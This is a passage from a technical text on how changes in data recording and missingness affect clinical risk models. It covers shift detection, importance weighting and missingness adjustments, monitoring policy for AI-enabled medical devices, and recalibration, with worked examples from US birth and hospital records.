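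For a single yes-or-no input, the classifier's AUROC is easy to calculate. If the input is "yes" for a share $p$ of records in one year and $q$ in the other, the AUROC is

$$0.5 + \frac{|p-q|}{2}$$

The share of US births with no usable smoking answer fell from about 14% in 2013 to about 6% in 2014, so a classifier that used only this flag to tell the two years apart would have an AUROC of 0.54. A switch from old to new diagnosis codes would give an AUROC near 1, even if a conversion table could restore most of the lost accuracy. The AUROC therefore measures how different the years look, not how much the difference hurts predictions. A classifier that uses all the variables will also pick up real changes in patients. Restricting it to the missingness indicators would show whether flagged gaps alone can separate the years.

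A *kernel two-sample test* compares the years without training a classifier. It uses a function $k$ that scores how similar two records are, and calculates the *maximum mean discrepancy*:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random records from one year, and $y$ and $y'$ are random records from the other. The result is above zero if records resemble others from their own year more than they resemble records from the other year. For the smoking flag, with a similarity of 1 for records that match and 0 for those that don't, the result is $2(p-q)^2$, or 0.013. To see whether chance could explain it, the analyst shuffles the year labels many times and recalculates the result each time. With enough records, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant, as it does in the two-proportion test.

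Both methods compare two periods, so the analyst has to choose the date that separates them. Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues (2020), in *EHRtemporalVariability*, describe free software that helps find the date of a change. It draws a heat map with a column for each month and a row for each value of an item, coloured by how common the value was. It also calculates how much each month's distribution differs from every other month's, and plots the months as points, with similar months close together. A gradual trend appears as a line of points, seasons as loops, and a sudden change as a gap.

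They tried it on 512,000 deaths in the Valencia region of Spain between 2000 and 2012. The map of causes of death has a gap in 2009, after Spain updated its death certificate. Vague causes such as "symptoms and signs" were recorded less often and high blood pressure more often, even though the registry had already corrected the causes retrospectively. Flu epidemics also appear on the map, as isolated months, so a reader needs to know some history to tell a change in the certificate from an outbreak.

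The records of 12,000 autism patients at Boston Children's Hospital have a similar gap in October 1998. It coincides with a yearly update of the diagnosis codes, but the researchers found no apparent connection between the gap and the documented changes, so a check of the documentation alone would have missed it. They suspect a change in the hospital's systems or procedures but never found the exact cause.

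### Whether shifts in the data track accuracy

A change in a model's inputs is a useful warning only if it tends to come with a loss of accuracy. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, tested this on 239,246 admissions to Beth Israel Deaconess from 2008 to 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. They mapped how the inputs, mainly patient characteristics and broad groups of diagnosis and procedure codes, changed over time. Separately, they trained models on each year's data to predict death and tested each model on all twelve years.

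The inputs and the models' performance both split into an earlier and a later period around the switch to ICD-10 codes. Models generally did better when their training and test years came from the same period. The researchers tested whether the split in inputs matched the split in performance, using random forests and gradient boosting (another method that combines decision trees), six performance measures and two ways of grouping the years. The P-values were 0.02 or 0.03, except for one of 0.08 for the sensitivity of gradient boosting.

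The evidence is weaker than those P-values suggest. For the sensitivity of random forests, the inputs split after 2014 and performance split after 2013, so the groupings disagree about one year out of twelve, which gives a P-value of about 0.02. But the test treats the years as independent, although neighbouring years resemble each other. Anything else that changed once around 2014 would also match just as well. The admission years can be off by one, because the public data don't give exact dates, but the researchers repeated the analysis with the original three-year groups and reached the same main conclusions. Still, the study has only one large break, so it can't show how often such a map would raise an alarm when accuracy was stable.

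Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) examined more changes in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Their neural network predicts whether a patient will die in hospital within two weeks, from 91 inputs such as laboratory tests and imaging reports. The monitoring doesn't need the new patients' outcomes. It reduces each patient's data to the predictions of a network trained on the original data, then compares the original and new patients' predictions with a kernel test. This combination did best of the several methods the researchers tested on artificial changes.

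Two of the detected shifts came from changes in how often one hospital ordered blood tests for BNP, a sign of heart strain, and D-dimer, a sign of blood clots. The changes occurred in 2015 and 2018, though the paper is inconsistent about which came first. Around these shifts, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. With the change in BNP testing, it fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system. Some of these groups were small, and the quoted standard deviations seem to come from retraining the network with different random starts, so they may leave out chance differences between patients.

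The monitoring didn't flag every change. In February 2015, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which detects heart damage, but the kernel test found no shift. That may be correct if the model's predictions hardly changed, but anyone who wants to know about every new test would have to hear from the laboratory. A detected shift also doesn't always mean a loss of accuracy. An earlier preprint, *Diagnosing and remediating harmful data shifts for the responsible deployment* (2023), reports a shift for patients aged 45 to 64 without any fall in AUROC.

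Methods that ignore outcomes cannot detect some failures. In the earlier example, 500 patients with a risk of 8% lacked an item because they were too ill to answer. Suppose that next year the hospital finds a way to question ill patients, but a software fault deletes the item for 500 ordinary patients, whose risk is 3.6%. The missing rate stays the same, and so do the predictions if the two groups look alike in their other items. The model now predicts more than twice as many deaths in this group as will occur, but the hospital cannot detect the error until it has the outcomes.

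### Waiting for outcomes

A baby born in December 2024 could die in December 2025 and still count as an infant death, and the states then have to match the birth and death certificates. This is why CDC's linked-file guide for deaths in 2024 covers complete follow-up only for babies born in 2023. An analyst who can't wait could track deaths in the first 28 days, which are about two thirds of infant deaths in the US, and compare them with the model's predictions for similar babies in the training year. This gives an earlier warning but doesn't cover later deaths.

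Once outcomes are known, the analyst can compare observed deaths with predicted ones every month or quarter, overall and in the groups whose records changed. Small errors take time to detect. If a model predicts 50 deaths a quarter but the true average is 40, the typical quarterly shortfall is 10 deaths, or 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Over four quarters, the typical shortfall is 40 deaths, or 2.8 standard errors. *Cumulative sum* charts add up the differences over time, so they detect small persistent errors that separate quarterly checks would miss.

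A poor result can have causes other than the model's inputs. The model will seem to predict too many deaths if more deaths are not matched to births, or if doctors act on its warnings and save some patients.

### False alarms from repeated checks

Anyone who checks a model repeatedly will eventually see an alarm by chance. Foo and Chang measured how quickly this happens in a simulation with 40 patient profiles whose true risk was exactly at the decision threshold. They calculated an interval around each predicted risk as data accumulated. The interval should contain the threshold, and they counted a run as a failure if any interval at any look didn't:

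| Planned looks at the data | Failures with ordinary 95% intervals | Failures with corrected intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 53.9% | 0.4% |
| 8 | 65.1% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 76.2% | 0.4% |

Even a single look fails in 18.9% of runs, because it involves 40 intervals, each with a 5% chance of error. If the intervals were independent, the rate would be 87%. It is lower because they all come from the same fitted model.

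The correction divides the 5% error rate by the total number of intervals, which is 800 for 40 profiles and 20 looks. Each corrected interval extends 4.0 standard errors on each side instead of the ordinary 1.96, so detecting an error of a given size takes about four times as much data. The correction is stricter than necessary, since it is meant to limit runs with a failure to at most 5% but keeps them under 1%. The protection holds only if the analyst fixes the schedule in advance and doesn't add a look because the latest figures seem worrying.

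The simulation is about whether a model has enough training data, but the same arithmetic applies to monitoring. Subasri and colleagues simulated running a kernel test every day for a year and a half, each time on the latest 14 days of patients. At a significance level of 1%, about five of those tests would raise an alarm by chance, probably in clusters because neighbouring windows share 13 of their 14 days. A hospital could reduce alarms by requiring several positive tests in a row or by using windows that don't overlap, but it would then detect real changes later.

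### Estimating accuracy before the outcomes arrive

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to estimate a model's error in a new population without any outcomes from it. They also deal with *selective labels*, the problem that some outcomes are known only for patients whom doctors chose to test. Their setting is a move between hospitals, but the same calculation could apply to a later year. Here is an invented example:

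| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients, training year | 80% | 20% |
| Share of patients, later year | 50% | 50% |
| Share whom doctors tested, training year | 25% | 75% |
| Model's average error | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The average error among tested patients in the training year is 0.186. Among all patients that year it is 0.14, and in the later year it will be 0.20. To get from the first figure to the last, the analyst gives each tested patient a weight:

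$$\frac{\text{share in later year}}{\text{share in training year}} \times \frac{1}{\text{chance of being tested}}$$

The weight is 2.5 for a younger patient and 3.3 for an older one, and the weighted errors come to 0.20 per patient. With many inputs, these weights can be unstable. Ulichney and Coston therefore predict the error for each new patient, average those predictions, and use the weighted patients only to correct that average. Moderate mistakes in the weights or the predicted errors then affect the estimate less.

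They tested the method with intensive care records from several US hospitals, using real patients and simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. In the three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones, it had the least bias of four methods. Its typical error was among the smallest, though a method that corrected only one of the two problems sometimes did about as well. They also applied it to real outcomes, such as a raised BNP level, but couldn't check which estimate was right because tests that doctors didn't order have no results.

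The method assumes that the risk for any given set of inputs stays the same and that every kind of new patient also appears in the original data. When the researchers changed that risk, as unflagged missingness does, all the methods became biased. The method could work for flagged missingness that depends only on recorded items, but not if the later year lacks an item that was never missing in training. It is therefore least reliable for some of the most damaging changes in recording.

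### Who has to do the monitoring

In September 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on how to measure the performance of AI-enabled medical devices in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* lists six topics, including what should trigger a closer look and what should happen next. The agency's research programme *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* aims to detect changes in the inputs of such devices and explain changes in their performance.

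Hospitals and medical groups told the FDA that monitoring should be the manufacturers' job, MedTech Dive reported, and many hospitals don't have the resources for it. Some manufacturers want to rely on the quality systems they already have to run, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Those systems include procedures for handling complaints, but somebody has to notice a problem before complaining, and a doctor who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice that predictions have become 20% too high. European Union law already makes manufacturers responsible for surveillance after sale, as *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* explains.

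Detecting a change in recording requires knowledge of the model and its training data, which the manufacturer has, and of when forms, laboratory tests or software change, which the hospital has. Neither can do the whole job unless the other shares its information.

On December 3, 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled medical devices. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, had described the work two weeks earlier, in remarks covered by Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help it develop a framework for measuring how devices perform over time. Schabacker gave no timetable, budget or hospital names, so ECRI still seems to be working out how to monitor the devices. It has also begun collecting reports of AI-related problems from hospitals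 and clinicians. Schabacker urged hospitals to decide, before introducing a tool, who has the authority to intervene when it fails.

The contract concerns medical devices, but hospitals also build risk models for their own patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA head, argues that Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres build for their own use. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he opposes both regulating them as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

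## Correcting a model before new outcomes are available

A year's birth records are complete long before anyone knows which babies will die before their first birthday. Until then, an analyst has inputs and outcomes for the training year but only inputs for the later year. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) points out that fitting a model for the later year from these data requires an assumption about how the two years are related. If the records flag missing values, the usual assumption is that records with the same inputs and flags have the same risk in both years. Without flags, the analyst needs an assumption about how values go missing.

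### Weighting the training records

*Importance weighting* reweights the training records so that their mix of inputs matches that of the later year. It suits data in which missing values are flagged and occur either at random or in a way that depends only on fully recorded items, because missingness shift is then a case of covariate shift.

Let $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{later}}(x)$ be the shares of records with inputs $x$, including the missingness flags, and let $\ell(x)$ be a model's average error for patients with those inputs. The model's average error in the later year is

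$$\sum_x p_{\text{later}}(x)\,\ell(x) = \sum_x p_{\text{train}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{later}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\,\ell(x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the training records, with each record weighted by $p_{\text{later}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$. Under covariate shift, $\ell(x)$ is the same in both years, so the analyst can calculate it from training outcomes. The model with the smallest weighted error on the training records is therefore the best for the later year.

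In the earlier example with two blood tests, $X_1$ was missing for a random half of the training patients and the developer filled the gaps with the median. Suppose it is missing for only 10% of later patients. Complete training records then get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the others get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Here are the results for the later patients:

| Model | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Median fill, no weighting | 0.156 |
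| Median fill, weighted | 0.089 |
| Separate models with and without $X_1$, no weighting | 0.044 |

The median-fill model uses one formula for both groups of patients, so its coefficients are a compromise between them. Importance weighting shifts that compromise towards the patients who are more common in the later year. Weighting wouldn't change the separate models, because each is fitted to only one group. Zhou and colleagues note that, in general, if every kind of later record also occurs in training, covariate shift requires a correction only when the model has the wrong form.

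Weighting also makes the estimates noisier. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$. If half of 1,000 records have a weight of 1.8 and the other half have 0.2, the effective sample size is about 610. If one record has a weight of 100 and the other 999 have 0.9, it is about 92.

Weighting can't correct a model when the relationship between missing data and risk has changed. In the earlier example of a software fault, the share of patients without an item rose from 5% to 15%, and their average risk fell from 8% to 5.07%. Weighting would count each patient who lacked the item before the fault three times, but the average risk of these patients would still be 8%.

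A similar mismatch can occur within a single year. An imputation model learns from patients with recorded values, then fills in values for patients who may be older or sicker. *Distribution Shift in Missing Data Imputation* (2026) uses importance weights to correct for this difference when the data are missing at random.

### Getting the weights from a classifier

With many inputs, most combinations are too rare to count directly. The classifier that tells two years apart, described earlier as a way to detect a change, can estimate the weights instead. Suppose it learns from $n_{\text{train}}$ training records and $n_{\text{later}}$ later ones, and let $c(x)$ be the probability it gives that a record with inputs $x$ comes from the later year. If those probabilities are right, then

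$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)} = \frac{n_{\text{later}}\;p_{\text{later}}(x)}{n_{\text{train}}\;p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

so the importance weight is the classifier's odds multiplied by $n_{\text{train}}/n_{\text{later}}$.

For example, a sample might contain equal numbers of US births from 2013 and 2014, with no usable smoking answer for 14% of the 2013 births and 6% of the 2014 births. Among the births without a usable answer, 30% are from 2014, so the odds of being from 2014 are 0.3/0.7 and the weight is 0.43. Births with a usable answer get a weight of 1.09.

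The classifier has to be well calibrated, especially for probabilities near 1, where a small error can change the weight greatly. With equal numbers of records from each period, a probability of 0.99 gives a weight of 99, and 0.995 gives a weight of 199. The analyst should also restrict the classifier to the risk model's inputs and flags. Using other variables that differ between the years would make the weights more uneven without correcting anything in the model.

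### When the training records have no such gap

If a pattern of missing values never occurs in the training data, $p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is zero and the weight is undefined. For example, the 2014 birth file lacks "treatment to stop early labour", and no weighting of the 2013 records can reproduce that. The classifier would separate the two years perfectly and give every training record a weight of zero.

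Researchers who study the theory of weighting often assume that the weights have an upper limit, as Zhang and colleagues do in their proofs. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) covers weights with no upper limit, but it still requires the density ratio to exist.

If an item is no longer recorded for any patient, the analyst can delete it from the training records and refit the model to the same outcomes. In the earlier example of sickness and treatment dose, this changes the weight on the dose from −1 to −0.1 and cuts the error from 10 to 1.9. This method works if the patients themselves haven't changed. If the item is missing from only some records, the analyst can reproduce the later year's gaps in similar training records, provided that the gaps depend only on items that are always recorded.

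Kirchmeyer, Gallinari and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised domain adaptation with non-stochastic missing data*, addressed the harder case in which the population also changes. Their neural network learns from complete training data to generate a summary of the missing inputs from the remaining ones. This requires the two sets of inputs to be related in the same way in both populations. They tested it on handwritten digits, product reviews and online advertising, not medical records.

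If a later year adds an item that wasn't recorded in the training data, the analyst can't learn how it relates to the outcome until new outcomes arrive.

### A test on US births from 2016 to 2024

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a test of importance weighting on US birth records. They fitted linear models to births from 2016 and used them to predict the weight in kilograms of babies born in 2024. The models had a constant and, after coding, 27 inputs, including the mother's age, smoking, education and prenatal care.

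In each of 1,000 runs, they drew between 50 and 200 births with known weights from 2016 and the inputs of 1,000 births from 2024. They tested the models on another 1,000 births from 2024. They estimated the importance weights with KLIEP, which fits the ratio $p_{\text{later}}/p_{\text{train}}$ directly as a sum of bell-shaped curves, without a classifier.

They also proposed a compromise between full weighting and none. It raises each weight to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, so that a weight of 100 becomes 10 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 1 at $\lambda = 0$. They fitted a model for each of 11 values of $\lambda$ and averaged the models. The averaging rule favours mixtures that predict much like the fully weighted model but penalises mixtures that are very sensitive to noise.

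The table shows the excess error, which is how much worse a method's average squared error was than that of the best of ten methods in the same run. The values are in square kilograms, multiplied by 100:

| Training births | No weighting | Full weighting | Averaged weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.117 | 1.423 | 1.031 |
| 100 | 0.261 | 0.349 | 0.217 |
| 150 | 0.113 | 0.183 | 0.077 |
| 200 | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

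Full weighting was worse than no weighting at all four sample sizes, and averaged weighting was the best of the ten methods at each. But the gains from averaging were small. Compared with no weighting, it reduced squared error by 0.0009 with 50 births and 0.0004 with 200. If a good prediction is off by about 400 grams (0.4 kg), its squared error is 0.16, so these reductions are about half a percent or less.

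The training samples were also very small. This test used no more than 200 births for training, although the researchers had pools of up to 300,000 from each year. With 50 births and 28 coefficients to estimate, noise affects a model far more than it would with millions of births. The disadvantage of full weighting shrank from 0.306 to 0.011 as the sample grew, so it might outperform the unweighted model with more data.

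The test provides little evidence about missing data, because the researchers dropped every record with a missing input, separately in each year. The weights therefore corrected only for differences between complete records.

Dropping those records probably created some of the apparent change in American mothers between 2016 and 2024. Marital status was one of the inputs, and the public files have not included it for California births since the 2017 data. The 2016 sample could therefore include California births, but the 2024 sample could not.

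### Adjusting for gaps that look like a "no"

When missing values are unflagged, the risk among patients with a recorded "no" can change, so importance weighting no longer gives the right answer. Zhou and colleagues found another way to adjust the model. Their method assumes that patients and outcomes are the same in both years, that each input goes missing at random at a constant rate, and that gaps in different inputs are independent.

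In the earlier smoking example, the training records had 100 readmissions among 1,000 patients with a "yes" and 260 among 9,000 with a "no". Suppose the later form records 2,000 smokers among 10,000 patients. If smoking itself hasn't changed, the form now catches twice as many smokers as before. Because the old form missed smokers at random, the 2,000 should have the same 10% readmission rate, or 200 readmissions. The total is still 360, which leaves 160 among the 8,000 patients with a "no", or 2.00%. This rate is exactly right, even though the analyst has no later outcomes and doesn't know which old "no" answers were wrong.

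The analyst doesn't need to know the actual missing rates either. If a form records smoking for 25% of patients, perhaps half of them smoke and the form misses half of the smokers, or perhaps a quarter smoke and the form misses nobody. For the adjustment, only the ratio between the years matters:

$$r_j = \frac{\text{share of later records with a non-zero value of input } j}{\text{share of training records with a non-zero value of input } j}$$

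If the true values haven't changed, $r_j$ is also the ratio of the two recording rates.

To extend this to several inputs, recall that linear regression depends on the data only through averages of products. Its weights are $\beta = A^{-1}b$, where $A_{ij}$ is the average of $\tilde X_i \tilde X_j$ and $b_j$ is the average of $\tilde X_j Y$. A product of two different inputs is non-zero only if the form recorded both, so its average changes by both ratios. A square, or a product with the outcome, needs only one recorded value:

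$$A_{ij}^{\text{later}} = r_i r_j A_{ij}^{\text{train}} \;\; (i \neq j), \qquad A_{jj}^{\text{later}} = r_j A_{jj}^{\text{train}}, \qquad b_j^{\text{later}} = r_j\, b_j^{\text{train}}$$

The model's constant counts as an input that is always recorded, with a ratio of 1. The analyst calculates the new averages and solves for the new weights. (Zhou and colleagues' main formula for the weights prints $1-r_j$ where $r_j$ belongs, but the end of their appendix has it right.)

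Take the earlier example of two fields that hold the same measurement. In training, the first field was filled in for 10% of patients and the second for 90%, and later these rates swap. The ratios are 9 and 1/9. If the measurement has a variance of 1, the averages are:

| Average of | Training year | Multiply by | Later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tilde X_1^2$ | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| $\tilde X_2^2$ | 0.90 | 1/9 | 0.10 |
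| $\tilde X_1 \tilde X_2$ | 0.09 | 9 × 1/9 | 0.09 |
| $\tilde X_1 Y$ | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| $\tilde X_2 Y$ | 0.90 | 1/9 | 0.10 |

The new weights solve

$$0.90\beta_1 + 0.09\beta_2 = 0.90, \qquad 0.09\beta_1 + 0.10\beta_2 = 0.10$$

which gives 0.99 for the first field and 0.11 for the second, the reverse of the old weights. If noise is negligible, the error falls from 73% of the outcome's variance to 10%.

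This correction would not have fixed the old models at Beth Israel Deaconess in 2008. The new heart rate field was empty in every earlier record, so calculating its ratio would require dividing by zero. Ratios are also unreliable for rarely recorded inputs. Suppose an input is non-zero in 10% of 10,000 training records and 20% of 10,000 later ones. The ratio is 2, with a 95% range of about 1.86 to 2.14. Zhou and colleagues' bound, which holds under weaker assumptions, allows an error of 0.44 in either direction.

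Records from the later year can reduce the reliance on these assumptions. They contain no outcomes, but the analyst can use them to measure the products of inputs directly, and then needs the ratios only for the products of inputs with the outcome. Comparing the measured products with those the formula predicts also tests whether gaps in different inputs are independent. For example, if a form drops two questions together for half of the patients, the average product of the two inputs falls by half, but the formula predicts a fall of three quarters because it assumes the gaps are independent.

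### Why a rise in missingness is easier to correct

If missingness rises, the analyst can make the training records resemble later ones by deleting values. When $r_j$ is below 1, the analyst keeps each non-zero value with probability $r_j$ and otherwise sets it to zero. If the later form records only a quarter of smokers instead of half, $r_j$ is 0.5, so half of the recorded "yes" answers become "no". The "no" group then has a risk of about 3.26%, as it will in the later year. The analyst can fit any type of model to the masked records, including trees and neural networks. MIRRAMS, the robust training method from Lee and colleagues, also hides extra values, but at a rate chosen without seeing the later records.

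If missingness falls, masking can't help because the analyst can't tell which 1,000 of the 9,000 patients recorded as "no" are smokers. The adjusted averages still work because they require only totals, which the analyst can get by subtraction.

In principle, the same subtraction works for every combination of inputs and outcomes, so it isn't limited to linear models. Zhou and colleagues prove that the training distribution and the ratios determine the later year's full distribution of recorded inputs and outcomes. In practice, 20 yes-or-no inputs have about a million combinations. Most are rare, so their counts are noisy, and subtracting one count from another can give a negative number of patients.

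When missingness rises for some inputs and falls for others, Zhou and colleagues mask only the inputs whose missingness rises. They call this improper because the masked records still don't match those from the later year.

### How the adjustments performed

Zhou and colleagues first tested both adjustments on simulated data with two inputs. In the redundant example, adjusting the averages cut the linear model's error from 1.26 times the outcome's variance to 0.19 times, almost as low as if the model had been fitted to later outcomes. In the confounded example, the error fell from 1.10 to 0.21.

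Masking was only a partial fix here because missingness rose for one input and fell for the other. It reduced the linear model's errors to 0.47 and 0.49. In the redundant example, it raised XGBoost's error from 0.17 to 0.43, because XGBoost already handled the change and masking only removed useful data.

The next tests used real inputs from the census, bank and thyroid datasets, with simulated outcomes and gaps. These are the errors of the linear models, as a share of the outcome's variance:

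| Change in missingness | Method | Census | Bank | Thyroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose for every input | No adjustment | 0.437 | 0.371 | 0.350 |
| | Adjusted averages | 0.422 | 0.339 | 0.316 |
| | Masking | 0.420 | 0.338 | 0.293 |
| | Fitted to later outcomes | 0.420 | 0.338 | 0.298 |
| Rose for some, fell for others | No adjustment | 0.380 | 0.480 | 0.320 |
| | Adjusted averages | 0.363 | 0.442 | 0.291 |
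| | Masking | 0.373 | 0.459 | 0.291 |
| | Fitted to later outcomes | 0.362 | 0.433 | 0.251 |

When missingness rose for every input, masking did about as well as fitting the model to later outcomes. In the mixed case, adjusting the averages removed most of the avoidable error on the census and bank data but less than half on the thyroid data. The thyroid dataset has only 2,800 records, compared with more than 48,000 in each of the others, so its ratios were probably less accurate. In the mixed case, masking made XGBoost slightly worse on all three datasets.

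The simulations were favourable to the adjustments, because the gaps were random and the outcomes were exact linear functions of the true inputs. Zhou and colleagues also tried real data from intensive care units at two US hospitals, with 3,006 and 2,663 patients, about 10% of whom died within 48 hours. They trained linear models at one hospital and tested them at the other:

| Method | AUROC, hospital 2 to 1 | Squared error, 2 to 1 | AUROC, hospital 1 to 2 | Squared error, 1 to 2 |
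|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.593 | 0.143 | 0.576 | 0.122 |
| Adjusted averages | 0.540 | 0.439 | 0.556 | 0.373 |
| Masking | 0.555 | 0.142 | 0.511 | 0.196 |
| Same risk for everyone | 0.500 | 0.089 | 0.500 | 0.090 |

Adjusting the averages tripled the squared error, and both adjustments lowered the AUROC. Even the unadjusted models had a larger squared error than predicting the same risk for every patient.

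The assumptions almost certainly fail because the two hospitals treated different patients. At the first hospital, 14.1% of patients were African American, compared with 7.1% at the second. Under the adjustment's assumptions, this difference would mean that the second hospital failed to record the ethnicity of half its African American patients. Similarly, 19.4% of patients at the first hospital and 31.5% at the second were in a neurological unit, which surely reflects where the hospitals put their patients. Doctors may also have chosen tests according to how ill a patient was, in which case the missing data wouldn't be random.

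The same mistake can happen between two years in one place. In the earlier case, recorded smoking drops from 9% to 5% because fewer people smoke. If smokers have a risk of 10% and non-smokers 2%, the old model predicts 2.09% for patients recorded as "no", and their true risk is now 2.05%. Adjusting as if recording had worsened raises the prediction to 2.42%, 18% too high. An analyst should therefore rule out a real fall in smoking before using the adjustment.

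Zhou and colleagues suggest that their method would suit a sudden change in clerical practice at one place, where a single rule applies to all patients. They had no real data from such a change, so the method still needs to be tested on one.

### When the hidden value affects who gets recorded

Even within one hospital, the patients whose smoking a doctor records may differ from those whose smoking goes unrecorded. In the earlier example in which doctors mainly asked patients with a cough, recorded smokers had a risk of 12% and hidden smokers 8%. Here is what happens when doctors start asking everyone:

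| Recorded answer | Actual risk in the later year | Old model | Adjusted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 10.0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| "No" | 2.0% | 2.7% | 1.5% |

The adjustment assumes that the newly recorded smokers have the same 12% risk as those recorded earlier. It therefore moves too many readmissions out of the "no" group, and the prediction goes from a third too high to a quarter too low.

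To do better, an analyst needs information about the hidden smokers, which a proxy may provide. Suppose every patient in the training year also had a breath test that is positive for 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Of the 9,000 patients with a "no", 1,700 test positive. If $h$ of the 9,000 are hidden smokers, then $0.9h + 0.1(9{,}000 - h) = 1{,}700$, so $h$ is 1,000.

The outcomes then give the risks. There are 88 readmissions among the 1,700 patients who test positive and 152 among the 7,300 who test negative. With a risk of $a$ for hidden smokers and $b$ for non-smokers,

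$$900a + 800b = 88, \qquad 100a + 7{,}200b = 152$$

which gives $a$ = 8% and $b$ = 2%. When doctors start asking everyone, the analyst can combine the recorded and hidden smokers and correctly predict 10% for a "yes" and 2% for a "no".

This calculation assumes that the test is equally accurate for recorded and unrecorded smokers, and that its result does not help predict readmission once smoking is known. The test's false positive rate has to come from another study, because the "no" group includes smokers.

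Several later papers relax the assumption that gaps are random, but they solve different parts of the problem. *Zero Inflation as a Missing Data Problem* (2024) uses proxies to separate true zeros from false ones. *Label Shift Estimators for Non-Ignorable Missing Data* (2023) also uses a proxy and lets the chance that a value is missing depend on the value itself, but it estimates a population average rather than each patient's risk.

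*Density Ratio Estimation and Neyman Pearson Classification with Missing Data* (2023) comes closer to correcting a model for a later year. It estimates the density ratio used in importance weighting when a value's chance of being missing depends on the value itself, and when that pattern differs between the two samples. *Modeling Multivariate Missingness with Tree Graphs and Conjugate Odds* (2026) makes an assumption that lets an analyst apply what is learned from complete records to rare patterns of missing values.

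A hospital could also learn about hidden smokers from the training year's charts, because those patients' outcomes are already known. If staff read the full notes of 900 of the 9,000 patients with a "no", and the notes are accurate, they would find about 100 hidden smokers, about 8 of whom had returned to hospital. The 95% range for the hidden smokers' risk would be roughly 4% to 15%, which is too wide to rule out the 12% assumed in the adjustment. Checking all 9,000 charts would narrow the range to about 6% to 10%.

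## Updating a model once new outcomes are available

Once analysts know which patients from a later year died, they can compare the model's predictions with what happened and refit some or all of the model. Refitting more of the model can correct more kinds of error, but it requires estimating more parameters from the same deaths.

### From one new number to a new model

The smallest update shifts the intercept, which adds the same constant to every patient's log-odds:

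$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{new}} = a + \text{logit}\,p_{\text{old}}$$

The analyst chooses the $a$ that makes the predicted number of deaths equal the observed number. For a rare outcome, $a$ is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of observed to predicted deaths, so if a model predicted 50 deaths and 40 occurred, the shift is about −0.22.

*Logistic recalibration* also rescales the log-odds, which pulls extreme predictions in or spreads them out:

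$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{new}} = a + b\,\text{logit}\,p_{\text{old}}$$

These are the equations that define the calibration intercept and slope, used here to correct a model instead of to judge it.

A third option is to re-estimate only the inputs whose recording changed. If $C$ is the set of those inputs and $d_j$ is the correction to the weight on input $x_j$, then

$$\text{logit}\,p_{\text{new}} = a + \text{logit}\,p_{\text{old}} + \sum_{j \in C} d_j x_j$$

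In Foo and Chang's model of infant death, three inputs became much more complete in 2014, so this update would estimate four numbers. It would leave the weights on the other inputs unchanged, which isn't quite right if those inputs had partly served as proxies for the three when they were missing. Full retraining re-estimates every weight.

*External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied three of these updates to a model of success in fertility treatment. These are some of the weights:

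| | Original | Intercept shift | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Second treatment cycle | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| Sperm injected into the egg | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |

Rescaling multiplied every weight by the same factor, about 0.745. It therefore could not reproduce the full refit, which left the weight on the second cycle almost unchanged but removed the effect of sperm injection.

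### What a few dozen deaths can support

Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, tested repeated updates of a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They fitted it to US patients from 2007 to 2009, then updated it every quarter from 2010 to 2015. Each quarter had about 456 patients and 60 deaths.

| Quarterly update | Numbers estimated | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration slope |
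|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.79 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.76 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.77 |
| Full refit, latest quarter | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.02 |
| Full refit, latest eight quarters | 15 | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.76 |

The full refit mostly fitted noise because it had only four deaths per parameter. Its slope of 0.02 means that differences between patients' predicted risks were almost unrelated to differences in their real risks. With eight quarters of data, the full refit performed only as well as the simple intercept shift.

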